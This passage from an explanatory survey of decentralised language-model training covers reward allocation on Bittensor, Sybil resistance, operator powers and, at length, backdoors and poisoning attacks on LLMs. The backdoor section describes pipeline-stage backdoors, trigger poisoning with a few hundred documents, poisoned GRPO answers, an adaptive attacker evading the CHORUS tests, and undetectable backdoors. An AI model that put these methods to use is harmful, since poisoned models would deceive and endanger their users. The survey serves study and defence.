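The IOTA paper proposes a future method, CLASP, that would measure contributions by the loss. IOTA's central orchestrator sends each batch through a random peer in every layer and records the route and the resulting loss. Peers that often appear on high-loss routes become suspects. The published simulation had five layers of five peers each and a normal loss of 4.5, which a malicious peer raised by 10%. A single such peer would have an average loss of 4.95. Peers in the other layers would average 4.59 because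 they share a fifth of their routes with it. The other peers in its own layer would average 4.5 because they never share a route with it.

The 10% increase was an assumption of the simulation, which trained no model. A subtler attack would raise the loss less and take more batches to detect. CLASP also requires accurate loss reports and peers that do not collude across layers. It was not part of IOTA's first release.

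### Who earns the most on Bittensor

Both subnets depend on Bittensor to turn their scores into payments. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun examined how closely the network's payments had followed performance. They used daily records of 121,567 accounts in all 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025, and calculated correlations within each subnet. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise exactly in step, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.)

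| Correlation of earnings with | Peers | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| Own stake | 0.5–0.8 | 0.8–0.95 |
| Performance score | 0.1–0.3 | about 0.5 |

Stake therefore predicted peers' earnings much better than performance did. Judging by the squared correlations, a linear relationship with performance accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in their earnings, while one with stake accounted for between 25% and 64%. The richest 1% of accounts received 24% of the rewards in the median subnet.

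It is less clear that stake causes the higher earnings. In the payment formula that Lui and Sun reproduce, a peer's income depends on its scores and on the stake of the validators that gave them, not on its own stake. Successful peers may leave their earnings in the network, so that high income leads to high stake. The measure of performance is also weak. It reflects agreement among validators, who may copy one another's scores unless they must commit to their own first, so a low correlation with this measure does not prove that good work went unrewarded.

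Lui and Sun tested several changes to the formula on the historical data. A bonus of up to 20% for peers with good performance scores raised the correlation between performance and earnings by only 0.009. Basing payments entirely on those scores raised it by 0.36 and nearly eliminated the link between stake and earnings. The calculation assumes that peers would have behaved the same under the new rules, although they would have had a stronger reason to seek good scores dishonestly.

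The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides payments between subnets, and they predate the published Gauntlet and Covenant-72B results. They describe the network as a whole and are not a test of either system. Lui and Sun also work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, which may compete with Bittensor.

### Harmful updates with good scores

Lidin and colleagues concede that Gauntlet remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that its scores do not detect, and to a single bad update from a peer that still has a good rating. Scaling limits the damage from an oversized update, but not from one of normal length that points in a harmful direction.

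LossScore cannot reliably detect such an update, because it is an average over a small sample. Suppose an update doubles the loss from 2 to 4 on one text in 100,000 and changes nothing else. The average loss rises by 0.00002, and a validator that samples 500 texts has a 0.5% chance of including an affected one. If the update also slightly improves the model on ordinary text, the attacker gets paid for it. A backdoor may not change the loss on ordinary text at all.

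Peers can also try to earn a good score without doing the work. In *ACE* (2024), malicious participants in federated learning predicted the next change to the shared model and used the prediction to make their contributions look more valuable. The attack worked against five methods of measuring contributions, on three datasets, without making the final model worse. None of the six countermeasures tested stopped it effectively.

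The *ACE* experiments did not include Gauntlet. Gauntlet's assigned-data test should catch a peer that only predicts updates, because the prediction contains nothing specific to that peer's data. But the test records only whether the gain was larger on the assigned data, not by how much. A peer might pass by adding a little training on its assigned data to a predicted update, while doing much less work than the other peers. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on this.

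A pass-or-fail score can be even easier to exploit. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compared two payment schemes in a test in which 30 participants trained a small network on handwritten digits. Five of them cheated by sending zeros, random noise or old updates. One scheme paid according to a quality score, and random noise earned almost nothing. The other protected privacy by revealing only whether the score reached a fixed threshold, and paid everyone who passed the same amount. Late in training, random noise regularly passed, and its senders earned as much as honest participants. Gauntlet's graded payments avoid this problem, but its validators have to see the updates.

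Economic theory offers stronger guarantees for some simpler problems. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) considers participants who exaggerate their gradients or add noise to them to shift the shared result in their favour. It presents a payment scheme that limits what anyone can gain this way to a fixed amount, however long training lasts. Under earlier schemes, the possible gain grew without limit as training continued. Lidin and colleagues give no such proof for Gauntlet.

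The two successful runs also do not show how well Gauntlet resists attack, because they may have gone well only because nobody seriously tried to break its defences. Nobody appears to have tested Gauntlet against a known number of planted attackers, as Gorbunov and colleagues did with BTARD. Learn Bittensor says that training can tolerate only 5 to 7.5% faulty contributions, but does not explain the figure. If this is right, one bad peer among the 15 whose contributions are averaged (6.7%) would already be close to the limit.

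## Backdoors and other targeted poisoning

A backdoor can be harder to detect than an attack meant to make the whole model fail, which has to raise the average loss that every validator can measure. A backdoor acts only when its trigger appears, so it may leave that average unchanged. Rules that reject outliers also offer little protection, because the attacker can train mostly on the same task as everyone else and submit an update that looks much like an honest one.

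Quality tests of the finished model are no better at detecting backdoors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained 4-billion-parameter language models on either clean or poisoned text. On five standard tests, the clean model averaged 58.3% and the backdoored ones 58.5%.

### The first backdoors in federated learning

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) showed that a single participant could plant a backdoor in a shared model in a single round. The attacker's update outweighed all the others and replaced the shared model with one that still did its normal task well but made a mistake the attacker had chosen, such as classifying every car with a racing stripe as a bird. An unaltered photo of such a car is enough to trigger the backdoor.

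In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them could make the model suggest a word of the attacker's choice half the time. An attacker who could only poison the participants' data needed 400 of them for the same result. Krum made the attack more effective, because when it picks the attacker's update, it doesn't average that update with honest ones. Limiting each participant's influence and adding noise helped somewhat, but made the model less accurate at its main task. Many federated systems also encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum and can't inspect individual updates.

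*Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced backdoors that act on inputs that look easy but hardly ever occur in training or test data. It also gave theoretical reasons why backdoors are hard to defend against. In general, a model that resists backdoors must also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it, and preventing those is a major unsolved problem. Detecting a backdoor is also unlikely to be possible in a reasonable amount of computing time.

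### An attacker in the middle of a pipeline

In pipeline parallelism, a peer that holds a middle stage sees only activations, not the prompt or the answer. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that such a peer can still plant a backdoor. They divided a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four stages, gave the attacker the second, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The attacker wanted the finished model to answer dangerous requests whenever the prompt contained a secret word. It prepared its changes in advance on its own copy of the model and introduced them gradually.

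With the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%, as judged by another model. Fine-tuning without an attack also left about 20% of answers unsafe. The validation loss was almost the same as in a clean run. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests. A cruder version, which made the whole change at the start, did not survive this training.

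The experiment covers one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. It also assumes that the attacker has the original model and knows exactly which layers it will hold. Access to the original model is realistic because open runs usually start from public weights. An attacker who does not know which layers it will hold could prepare changes for every possible stage, but this would take more work.

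A more important limit is that only one peer held each stage. In the Agora run, several peers held copies of each stage, so averaging with the honest copies would have diluted the change. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence that works during training, so it is unknown whether a monitor like SENTINEL, which checks for unusual activations and gradients, would detect such a gradual change.

### A few hundred documents

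An attacker who can get text into the training data does not need to join the run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed was roughly constant across the model sizes they tested. Researchers used to express the requirement as a percentage of the data, which suggested that large models were safer because the attacker would have to write more. The study trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, using poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

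In fine-tuning too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survived later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

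Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour and continued through the later stages of training. Their models learned to operate a computer by typing commands, and the trigger was meant to make them run a program of the attacker's choosing. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all later training used clean data. The team gave the finished models each test prompt 32 times and counted the prompts on which the attacker's command appeared at least once:

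| Parameters | Trigger is an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger is a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The larger models were more vulnerable, and the more effective trigger was one that users might type on their own. But this attack took far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. The number of documents needed may therefore depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do, even if it hardly depends on the size of the model, as Souly and colleagues found.

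Honest peers can also introduce backdoors without knowing it. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) simulated ten honest participants who had collected some of their data from untrustworthy sources. When a tenth of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor worked on 93% to nearly 100% of questions containing the trigger. Krum kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the participants had poisoned data, but failed once most of them did. If all peers draw their batches from one poisoned public dataset, every peer is affected, so robust aggregation offers no protection.

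### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In decentralised reinforcement learning, peers exchange written answers, as in the INTELLECT-2 run, and an answer can carry poison too. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this for GRPO, a common method in which a model writes a group of answers to each problem and learns from the better ones. A program gives answer i a reward rᵢ, usually 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is not. The answer's advantage is then

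Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of four answers are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, so if a correct answer contains an irrelevant sentence, the model learns that sentence too.

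Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four peers, one of them malicious, training 1.5-billion-parameter models. They also tested two defences. In one, each peer checks whether its own model could plausibly have generated every token of an answer, which requires all peers to hold the same model. In the other, a separate language model evaluates the answers.

| What the honest models learned | Extent | Token check | Judge |
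|---|---|---|---|
| To insert a fixed phrase | nearly 100% of answers | stopped it | stopped it |
| That 2 and 2 make 5 | about 90% | did not stop it | models unlearned it after about 50 rounds |
| To load the attacker's software library | over 50% | stopped it | stopped it |
| To write needlessly long answers | more than twice the length | did not stop it | did not stop it |

The token check misses false arithmetic because a small model might well have written "5" by itself. It misses long answers because the attacker got them from the model being trained. INTELLECT-2 also checked the probability of each token to catch volunteers who used a weaker model, but such a check may miss the same attacks.

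The judge is hard to tune. A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted fewer than 4% of poisoned answers in two tests, but rejected a quarter of the good ones. A 32-billion-parameter judge rejected only 4% of the good answers but accepted 37% of answers containing the inserted phrase, often because it mainly assessed the mathematics.

The success of these attacks also depends on who chooses the problems. When peers choose their own, the attacker can write every answer in a group, and the false-arithmetic attack still worked when the attacker supplied a small share of the data. When all peers answer the same problems, each group also contains honest answers, and the inserted-phrase attack failed when the attacker's share was very small.

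Exact recomputation would be a stronger defence. If all peers hold the same model, use reproducible arithmetic and know the random seed behind each answer, any of them can regenerate an answer and check that it matches. Blagoev and colleagues proposed this but did not build it. The protocol would also have to assign the seeds, because otherwise a peer could try many seeds and submit the answer that suited it best, which would still pass the check.

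### Looking for too much agreement

Filters for updates have mostly looked for outliers. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FedGraph* that when language models are fine-tuned federatedly, honest updates differ widely because the participants hold different data, while attackers who share a goal submit unusually similar updates. In their tests, which had up to four malicious participants out of ten, the existing filters FLAME and FreqFed hardly helped. In one case, the trigger made a Llama model respond negatively 81% of the time without a defence, 88% with FLAME and 89% with FreqFed.

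FedGraph measures how closely each pair of updates points in the same direction and links the most similar pairs. It then drops participants whose position in the resulting network differs from the majority's. This reduced the 81% to zero. For backdoors that made a model give harmful or negative answers or refuse requests, the rate mostly fell below 10% and never exceeded 21%. When the trigger was meant to make the model misjudge a text's sentiment, the models still gave the attacker's answer 29 to 50% of the time, but on average they did so about as often without the trigger.

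In tests by Zhao and colleagues, FreqFed worked well when a minority of participants had poisoned data. One likely reason the results differ is that their participants all had similar data, so the poisoned updates stood out more. FedGraph is weak against a lone attacker, because there are no accomplices whose updates resemble the attacker's. It also requires a server that sees every update.

### CHORUS: testing an update before merging it

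*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORUS, a backdoor defence that needs no server. It is designed for peers that fine-tune a language model together by exchanging adapters, the small matrices that LoRA trains, with a few neighbours. Each peer averages the adapters it receives with its own, so a backdoor can spread from neighbour to neighbour, even through peers that have never seen a poisoned example.

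The experiments used 16 peers, each with three neighbours, and models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One attacker tried to make the other peers' models refuse any request that contained a trigger word. Without a defence, the models of the attacker's neighbours refused 48 to 63% of such requests on average, depending on the model and dataset.

Under CHORUS, a peer tests how each adapter behaves before merging it. The trigger is unknown, so the peer picks a random word. It gives the model a few sample conversations, including one in which a request containing that word is refused, and then makes another request containing the word. A backdoored adapter is much more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal. In one early round, the attacker's adapter refused 53% of these requests and an honest peer's refused 13%. All the peers that received the same adapter compare results and reject it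 if most measured a refusal rate above 25%.

This test becomes less reliable as the backdoor settles in, so a second test looks for the memorised refusal itself. The peers collect phrases that the suspect adapter tends to produce. For each phrase y, a peer calculates

Δ(y) = log-probability of y after seeing it in an example − log-probability without the example

averaged over the tokens of the phrase. A model that has never learned the phrase finds it unlikely at first, so the example makes a large difference. A model that has memorised it already finds it likely, so the example changes little. The peer divides the suspect adapter's Δ by its own and rejects the adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. For the attacker's refusal, one peer measured −0.08 for the suspect and 1.07 for itself, a ratio of −0.07.

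With both tests, the backdoor's success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%, about the rate at which a clean model refuses. CHORUS rejected all the attacker's adapters and at most 4.7% of honest ones. In the main setting, each test alone missed 8 to 10% of the attacker's adapters. The peers exchanged only about 400 extra bytes per adapter, but the runs took three to four times as long.

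The threshold of 0.1 is well above the attackers' highest ratio, 0.024, but only just below the lowest honest one, 0.110, and a different model or dataset could easily produce a lower honest ratio. CHORUS also requires most of every peer's neighbours to be honest. A peer with three neighbours can therefore tolerate at most one attacker, and someone who can join under several identities may be able to surround a peer.

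Biswas and colleagues tested an attacker that knew the first test and the words the honest peers used in it, and that trained its adapter to respond normally to those words. The peers still ejected it in the fifth round. By round 15, it passed the first test with all three neighbours, and only the second test kept it out. This was a single run, and the attacker did not try to evade the second test. An attacker that did might vary the wording of its refusals so that the adapter memorises no single phrase. It could also choose a different behaviour, such as writing insecure code, because both tests look only for refusals.

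### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, behavioural tests cannot catch every backdoor. Their first construction can add a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier. Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that passes the check, so nobody else can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who examined the model's parameters might still notice the check.

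The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the parameters and the training data, but it applies only to simpler kinds of model. One such model computes many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)) from an input x, with random g and b, and trains only the weights that combine them. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws each g so that its product with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and usually the model's answer as well. Distinguishing these vectors from honestly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

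Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. This result is consistent with the proof but much weaker, because it covers only the tests they ran. Neither the proof nor the tests show that a large language model can contain a backdoor that resists full inspection.

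The attacker in this construction controls only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest verifying the training and having several parties generate the randomness together through a coin-flipping protocol, which commit-reveal provides. The same precaution makes sense for the starting weights of a shared run, because a published hash can show that nobody has changed the weights since it was published, but not that whoever created them drew them honestly.

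### What each defence can stop

The table compares the main defences against four ways of introducing targeted harm.

| Defence | False update | Altered pipeline stage | Poisoned public data | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | limits a minority's influence | only if several peers hold each stage | no | no |
| Exact recomputation | yes, when checked | yes, when checked | no | yes, with assigned seeds |
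| Loss scoring | rarely | rarely | no | no |
| Statistical monitoring | some known kinds | unknown | no | implausible text only |

Robust aggregation can stop the single-round takeover demonstrated in 2018 by clipping or scaling updates so that no single one outweighs the rest. The attacker then has to spread the backdoor over many rounds, which gives random checks more chances to catch it. Without such checks, aggregation can still let through the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues used to plant backdoors.

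Exact recomputation exposes any altered gradient, whatever the attacker's purpose. But if a fixed public dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a peer that trains on them correctly computes bit-for-bit the same gradient as an honest validator. Committing to a hash of the dataset doesn't help, because the hash fixes the poisoned documents along with the rest.

Loss scoring offers the least protection. Gauntlet lets peers train on their own extra data, so a peer could include poisoned text and still get paid for a useful update. A validator could not recompute that update without knowing what the peer had added.

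The only remedies for poisoned public data are to select sources carefully and to search the text before training. If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, the search would have to be almost perfect. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit what the finished model can do, for example by running its commands in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve the risky ones.

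## Who may join, and who must still be trusted

The share of Byzantine peers that a proof allows is a share of identities, not people. In a permissionless run, an identity is often just a pair of cryptographic keys, and a program can generate thousands of pairs in seconds, so one person can outnumber everyone else. John Douceur described this in 2002 as the Sybil attack, and Gorbunov and colleagues warn that BTARD becomes vulnerable to it once new peers are allowed to join during training.

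Suppose a run has 100 equally powerful machines. Ninety belong to honest owners, who register one identity each. The attacker owns the other ten, which is 10% of the computing power, and registers 135 identities, giving it 60% of the 225 identities in the run. Most of the attacker's identities have no machine behind them, but they can still send numbers. If they all send −19, the coordinate-wise median is −19, whatever the honest peers send. Under BTARD's ELIMINATE rule, which removes one peer from each side, the attacker could sacrifice 90 identities to remove all 90 honest peers and have 45 left.

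More volunteers would not help, because the attacker could create more identities at almost no cost. Against 10,000 honest owners, the attacker would need 15,000 identities for the same share.

### What influence costs

A defence has to tie influence to something that one person cannot easily multiply. The oldest way is for an operator to approve each participant. If the operator verifies every owner and allows each only one identity, the attacker gets one identity out of 91, or 1.1%. To reach 60%, the attacker would have to invent 135 convincing owners. How hard that is depends on what the operator checks, because an email address is far easier to fake than a known university laboratory.

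BTARD instead requires a new peer to prove that it has honestly computed enough gradients over many consecutive steps before it may contribute. If each newcomer gets its own seed, and therefore its own batch, as existing members do, one gradient cannot count for two identities. An attacker with ten machines can then support ten identities out of 100. The rule, which Gorbunov and colleagues call a heuristic, is meant to make an attacker's influence proportional to its computing power.

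For that to work, the trial must keep a whole machine busy. If it took only a tenth of a machine's time, the attacker could pass it with 100 identities and outnumber the 90 honest peers. Identities must also require continued work after admission, or the attacker could move its machines to new identities and collect a majority over time. Random recomputation prevents this if it catches idle identities faster than the attacker can qualify new ones. With 100 peers, ten of them Byzantine, and ten validators per step, an identity that sends junk lasts about 11 steps on average. If the trial took 1,000 steps, the attacker could never build up a large group.

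Stake ties influence to money. If each identity requires a deposit of 100 tokens, an attacker with 1,000 can back ten of the network's 100 identities. Splitting the same money among more identities gains nothing if the system weights each one by its deposit. But an attacker with 13,500 tokens could back 135 identities against the other 90 and hold 60% of the influence with 10% of the computing power. It would get the deposits back unless somebody proved misconduct, so its cost is the risk of losing them and the lost use of the money in the meantime.

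| Condition for joining | Identities the attacker can use | Its share | What a 60% share would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 60% | 135 pairs of keys |
| Approval, one identity per owner | 1 | 1.1% | 135 false owners |
| Proof that a whole machine is working | 10 | 10% | 135 machines |
| Deposit of 100 tokens, with 1,000 available | 10 | 10% | 13,500 tokens |

Gauntlet chooses updates by score, so idle identities have no influence on the model. In the Covenant-72B run, nine updates would have been a majority in an average round. At eight B200 processors per peer, an attacker would need 72 processors, which a well-funded company could rent. The attacker would need fewer if it could pass off one update as the work of several identities.

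### Approved and open runs

INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 nodes, with 112 H100 processors between them, according to Lidin and colleagues. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that people could contribute only by renting H100s that Prime Intellect, the company behind the run, had selected and offered on its platform for around $20 an hour. Such a contributor supplies money more than a machine, and probably has little chance to tamper with the training. The company said that people should later be able to use their own hardware. It accepted volunteers' machines for INTELLECT-2, but only to generate answers.

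Covenant-72B had no approval process, but its hardware requirement kept most people out. In the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues placed no conditions on who could register or what hardware participants used.

Agora attracted mostly consumer graphics cards, yet it had a stricter gate than Covenant-72B. A service called the Authorizer decides which machines may enter. Avraham and colleagues describe four kinds of check that an operator can switch on:

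- whether the machine has enough memory and a fast enough connection (the team settled on 200 megabits per second and a delay of 80 milliseconds);
- whether it is running an unmodified copy of the software;
- whether other peers can reach it;
- whether it belongs to an account that the operator can bar.

The Authorizer then gives the machine a signed credential with an expiry date, which other peers check whenever the machine connects. It also limits how many machines may join within a given period and decides which stage of the model each one holds. The team introduced both measures mainly to keep the run stable, but they also hinder Sybil attacks, because an attacker can't quickly add many machines or choose to concentrate them in one stage. Banning an account works only if the person behind it can't easily open another.

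The software check is important because each machine counts the training examples it has processed, and its weight in the average depends on that count. A modified program could report a higher number. Without attested hardware, an owner can in principle make a modified program pass for the original, so the check will stop casual cheats more reliably than determined ones.

CrowdGPT is at a much earlier stage. Its developers publish hashes of the model's starting weights, but keep them in the same repository as the weights, so anyone able to replace the weights could replace the hashes too. A better safeguard is that the developers generated the weights with a public program and a fixed seed, 42. Anyone can rerun the program and compare the results, and a match shows that the developers did not alter the weights after generating them. The model card does not mention any check on the updates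 that volunteers send back, or any limit on how many identities one person may use. It also gives two sizes for the model, 502 million and 657 million parameters, and the file sizes fit only the smaller figure.

### Roles with special powers

Keeping false identities and bad updates out usually takes somebody with more power than an ordinary peer, and that somebody could cheat as well.

| System | Role | What a dishonest holder could do | Could outsiders tell? |
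|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Psyche | Operator that approves participants | Admit accomplices, refuse rivals | Rivals know that they were refused, but not why |
| Covenant-72B | Validator with the most stake, which lists the accepted peers | Leave out honest peers, accept harmful updates | Partly, by scoring the updates again |
| Covenant-72B | The same validator, which supplies checkpoints | Give newcomers an altered model | Yes, if existing peers compare it with their own |
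| Covenant-72B | Cloudflare, which stores the updates | Delay or block a peer's upload | The peer would notice, but might blame its connection |
| Agora | Authorizer | Admit accomplices, exclude honest machines | Only that a machine lost access |
| Agora | Operator's averaging machines | Change the weights, plant a backdoor | Hardly, unless the loss rises |
| SENTINEL | Trusted validators, which monitor the activations and gradients that pipeline peers pass on | Ban honest peers, ignore accomplices | Only with access to the same activations and gradients |

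Covenant-72B is the easiest of these to check from outside. All peers must make their updates readable to the others, so anybody with suitable hardware can download the updates, measure how much each one lowers the loss and compare the results with the validator's list. A single odd choice would prove little, because the measurements are noisy and the validator also uses ratings from earlier rounds, but consistent favouritism should show up over time. A false checkpoint is easier to expose than favouritism because every active peer has a complete copy of the model.

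Contributors to Agora can check much less. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage average a different 5% of its parameters, so they cover the whole stage in 400 steps. Only machines belonging to Pluralis, the company that ran the project, calculate these averages. They send each contributor the difference between the average and the contributor's own values, and the contributor adds that difference to its copy. Contributors never see each other's weights, so they cannot repeat the calculation. A dishonest operator could add a small change to every difference and gradually alter the model however it liked.

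Avraham and colleagues also write that no single party ever has the full weights. That is true of contributors, who may join only the five middle stages and so never receive the weights of the first and last. But Pluralis, the operator, runs those two stages on its own machines, which also average the weights in the other stages and save the checkpoints, so it could presumably put the whole model together.

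The developers who write the training software have another kind of power. In the Covenant-72B run, fewer peers took part than the schedule required, so Lidin and colleagues stopped lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps to make training last longer. When progress later stalled, they reduced the outer learning rate, the factor by which the combined update changes the shared model, from 1 to 0.65. Both decisions look sensible, and the paper reports them. But a peer whose operator disagreed with the new outer rate could not have kept the old one, because its copy of the model would have diverged from the others.

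Special powers also determine who could halt a run. Credentials in Agora expire quickly, so the operator can remove a machine by not renewing its credential. The operator could stop the entire run even faster by switching off the first and last stages, and contributors could not restart training without the layers in those stages. Peers in the Covenant-72B run each had the full model, so they could have continued without the developers if they had agreed on a new validator and somewhere to store their updates.

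### Why operators keep these roles

Avraham and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for screening machines before they join. During Agora's 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. If a contributor disappeared while averaging part of the model, no peer would receive the average for that part, and the copies would start to diverge. Choosing machines with stable connections makes this less likely. Screening also avoids the disruption of finding and removing slow machines later, since one slow machine can hold up its whole stage.

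The team's own tests somewhat weaken the argument about averaging. When they shut down four of the operator's averaging machines in one stage mid-round, that round was incomplete, but later rounds succeeded. Agora can therefore survive losing some averaging machines, at least when the others remain. Dishonest averaging is a harder problem. In BTARD, peers can check one another's averages without downloading everything, but only when each peer's contribution can be recomputed from public data.

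The Covenant-72B developers chose cloud storage because peers could upload their updates without connecting to one another directly, and the validator could fetch and score them on its own schedule. The method requires storage that everyone can read, but it doesn't seem to require a single provider. Spreading the files over several providers would make it harder for one company to block a peer.

Most operators describe the present arrangement as temporary. Avraham and colleagues state that their run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and that they want a protocol that works without central orchestration. Agora already keeps its record of which machines are active in a table spread across the participants' computers. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* sets out a path for Psyche from a test network with approved participants towards full decentralisation. Psyche coordinates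 its runs on Solana, a public blockchain. This makes it harder to change a run's record unnoticed, but whoever sets the admission rules still decides who can take part.

Critics' main objection to the word "permissionless" is that it describes who can join a run, but not who chooses the updates, changes the settings or stops the payments. A volunteer may start work without anyone's approval and still depend on one company for the result.

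### The dispute over Bittensor

In 2026 Covenant AI, which developed Covenant-72B, made much the same complaint about Bittensor, the network it had used. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* dates the company's withdrawal to 10 April. Covenant AI ran three subnets on Bittensor, Templar, Basilica and Grail, and had trained the model on Templar. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the network's central promise, that no single entity controls it, was a lie. According to The Block, Dare named Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, as the main reason for leaving.

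Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre exits network as TAO falls 15* reports Dare's specific accusations. Dare alleged that Steeves had kept effective control of the "triumvirate" that formally governs the network, and had changed the network on his own. Dare also alleged that Steeves had cut off the new tokens that Covenant AI's subnets received, which were the team's income, and had arranged large sales of TAO, Bittensor's token, to put financial pressure on the company. Value The Markets' *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token* adds a complaint that the company had lost some of its powers to moderate. It also reports that Steeves rejected the accusations and said Bittensor was about to launch subnets that would run independently.

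These are allegations by one side in a commercial dispute. The blockchain should show whether and when the payments stopped, but not who wanted them stopped or why. Steeves's reported answer is about the network's future, so it does not settle who controlled it in April. If Dare is right about the payments, contributors could lose their income even when their updates are good and the validator has scored them fairly, and none of Gauntlet's checks would protect them against that.

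Dare's criticism also partly applies to Covenant AI's own run, in which peers depended on one validator's list, one storage company and the developers' choice of learning rates. But the company gave up control of the finished model. Lidin and colleagues released the intermediate and final checkpoints under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, so neither Bittensor nor Covenant AI can easily take the model back. Value The Markets reports that the company planned to continue its open-training work on other platforms.
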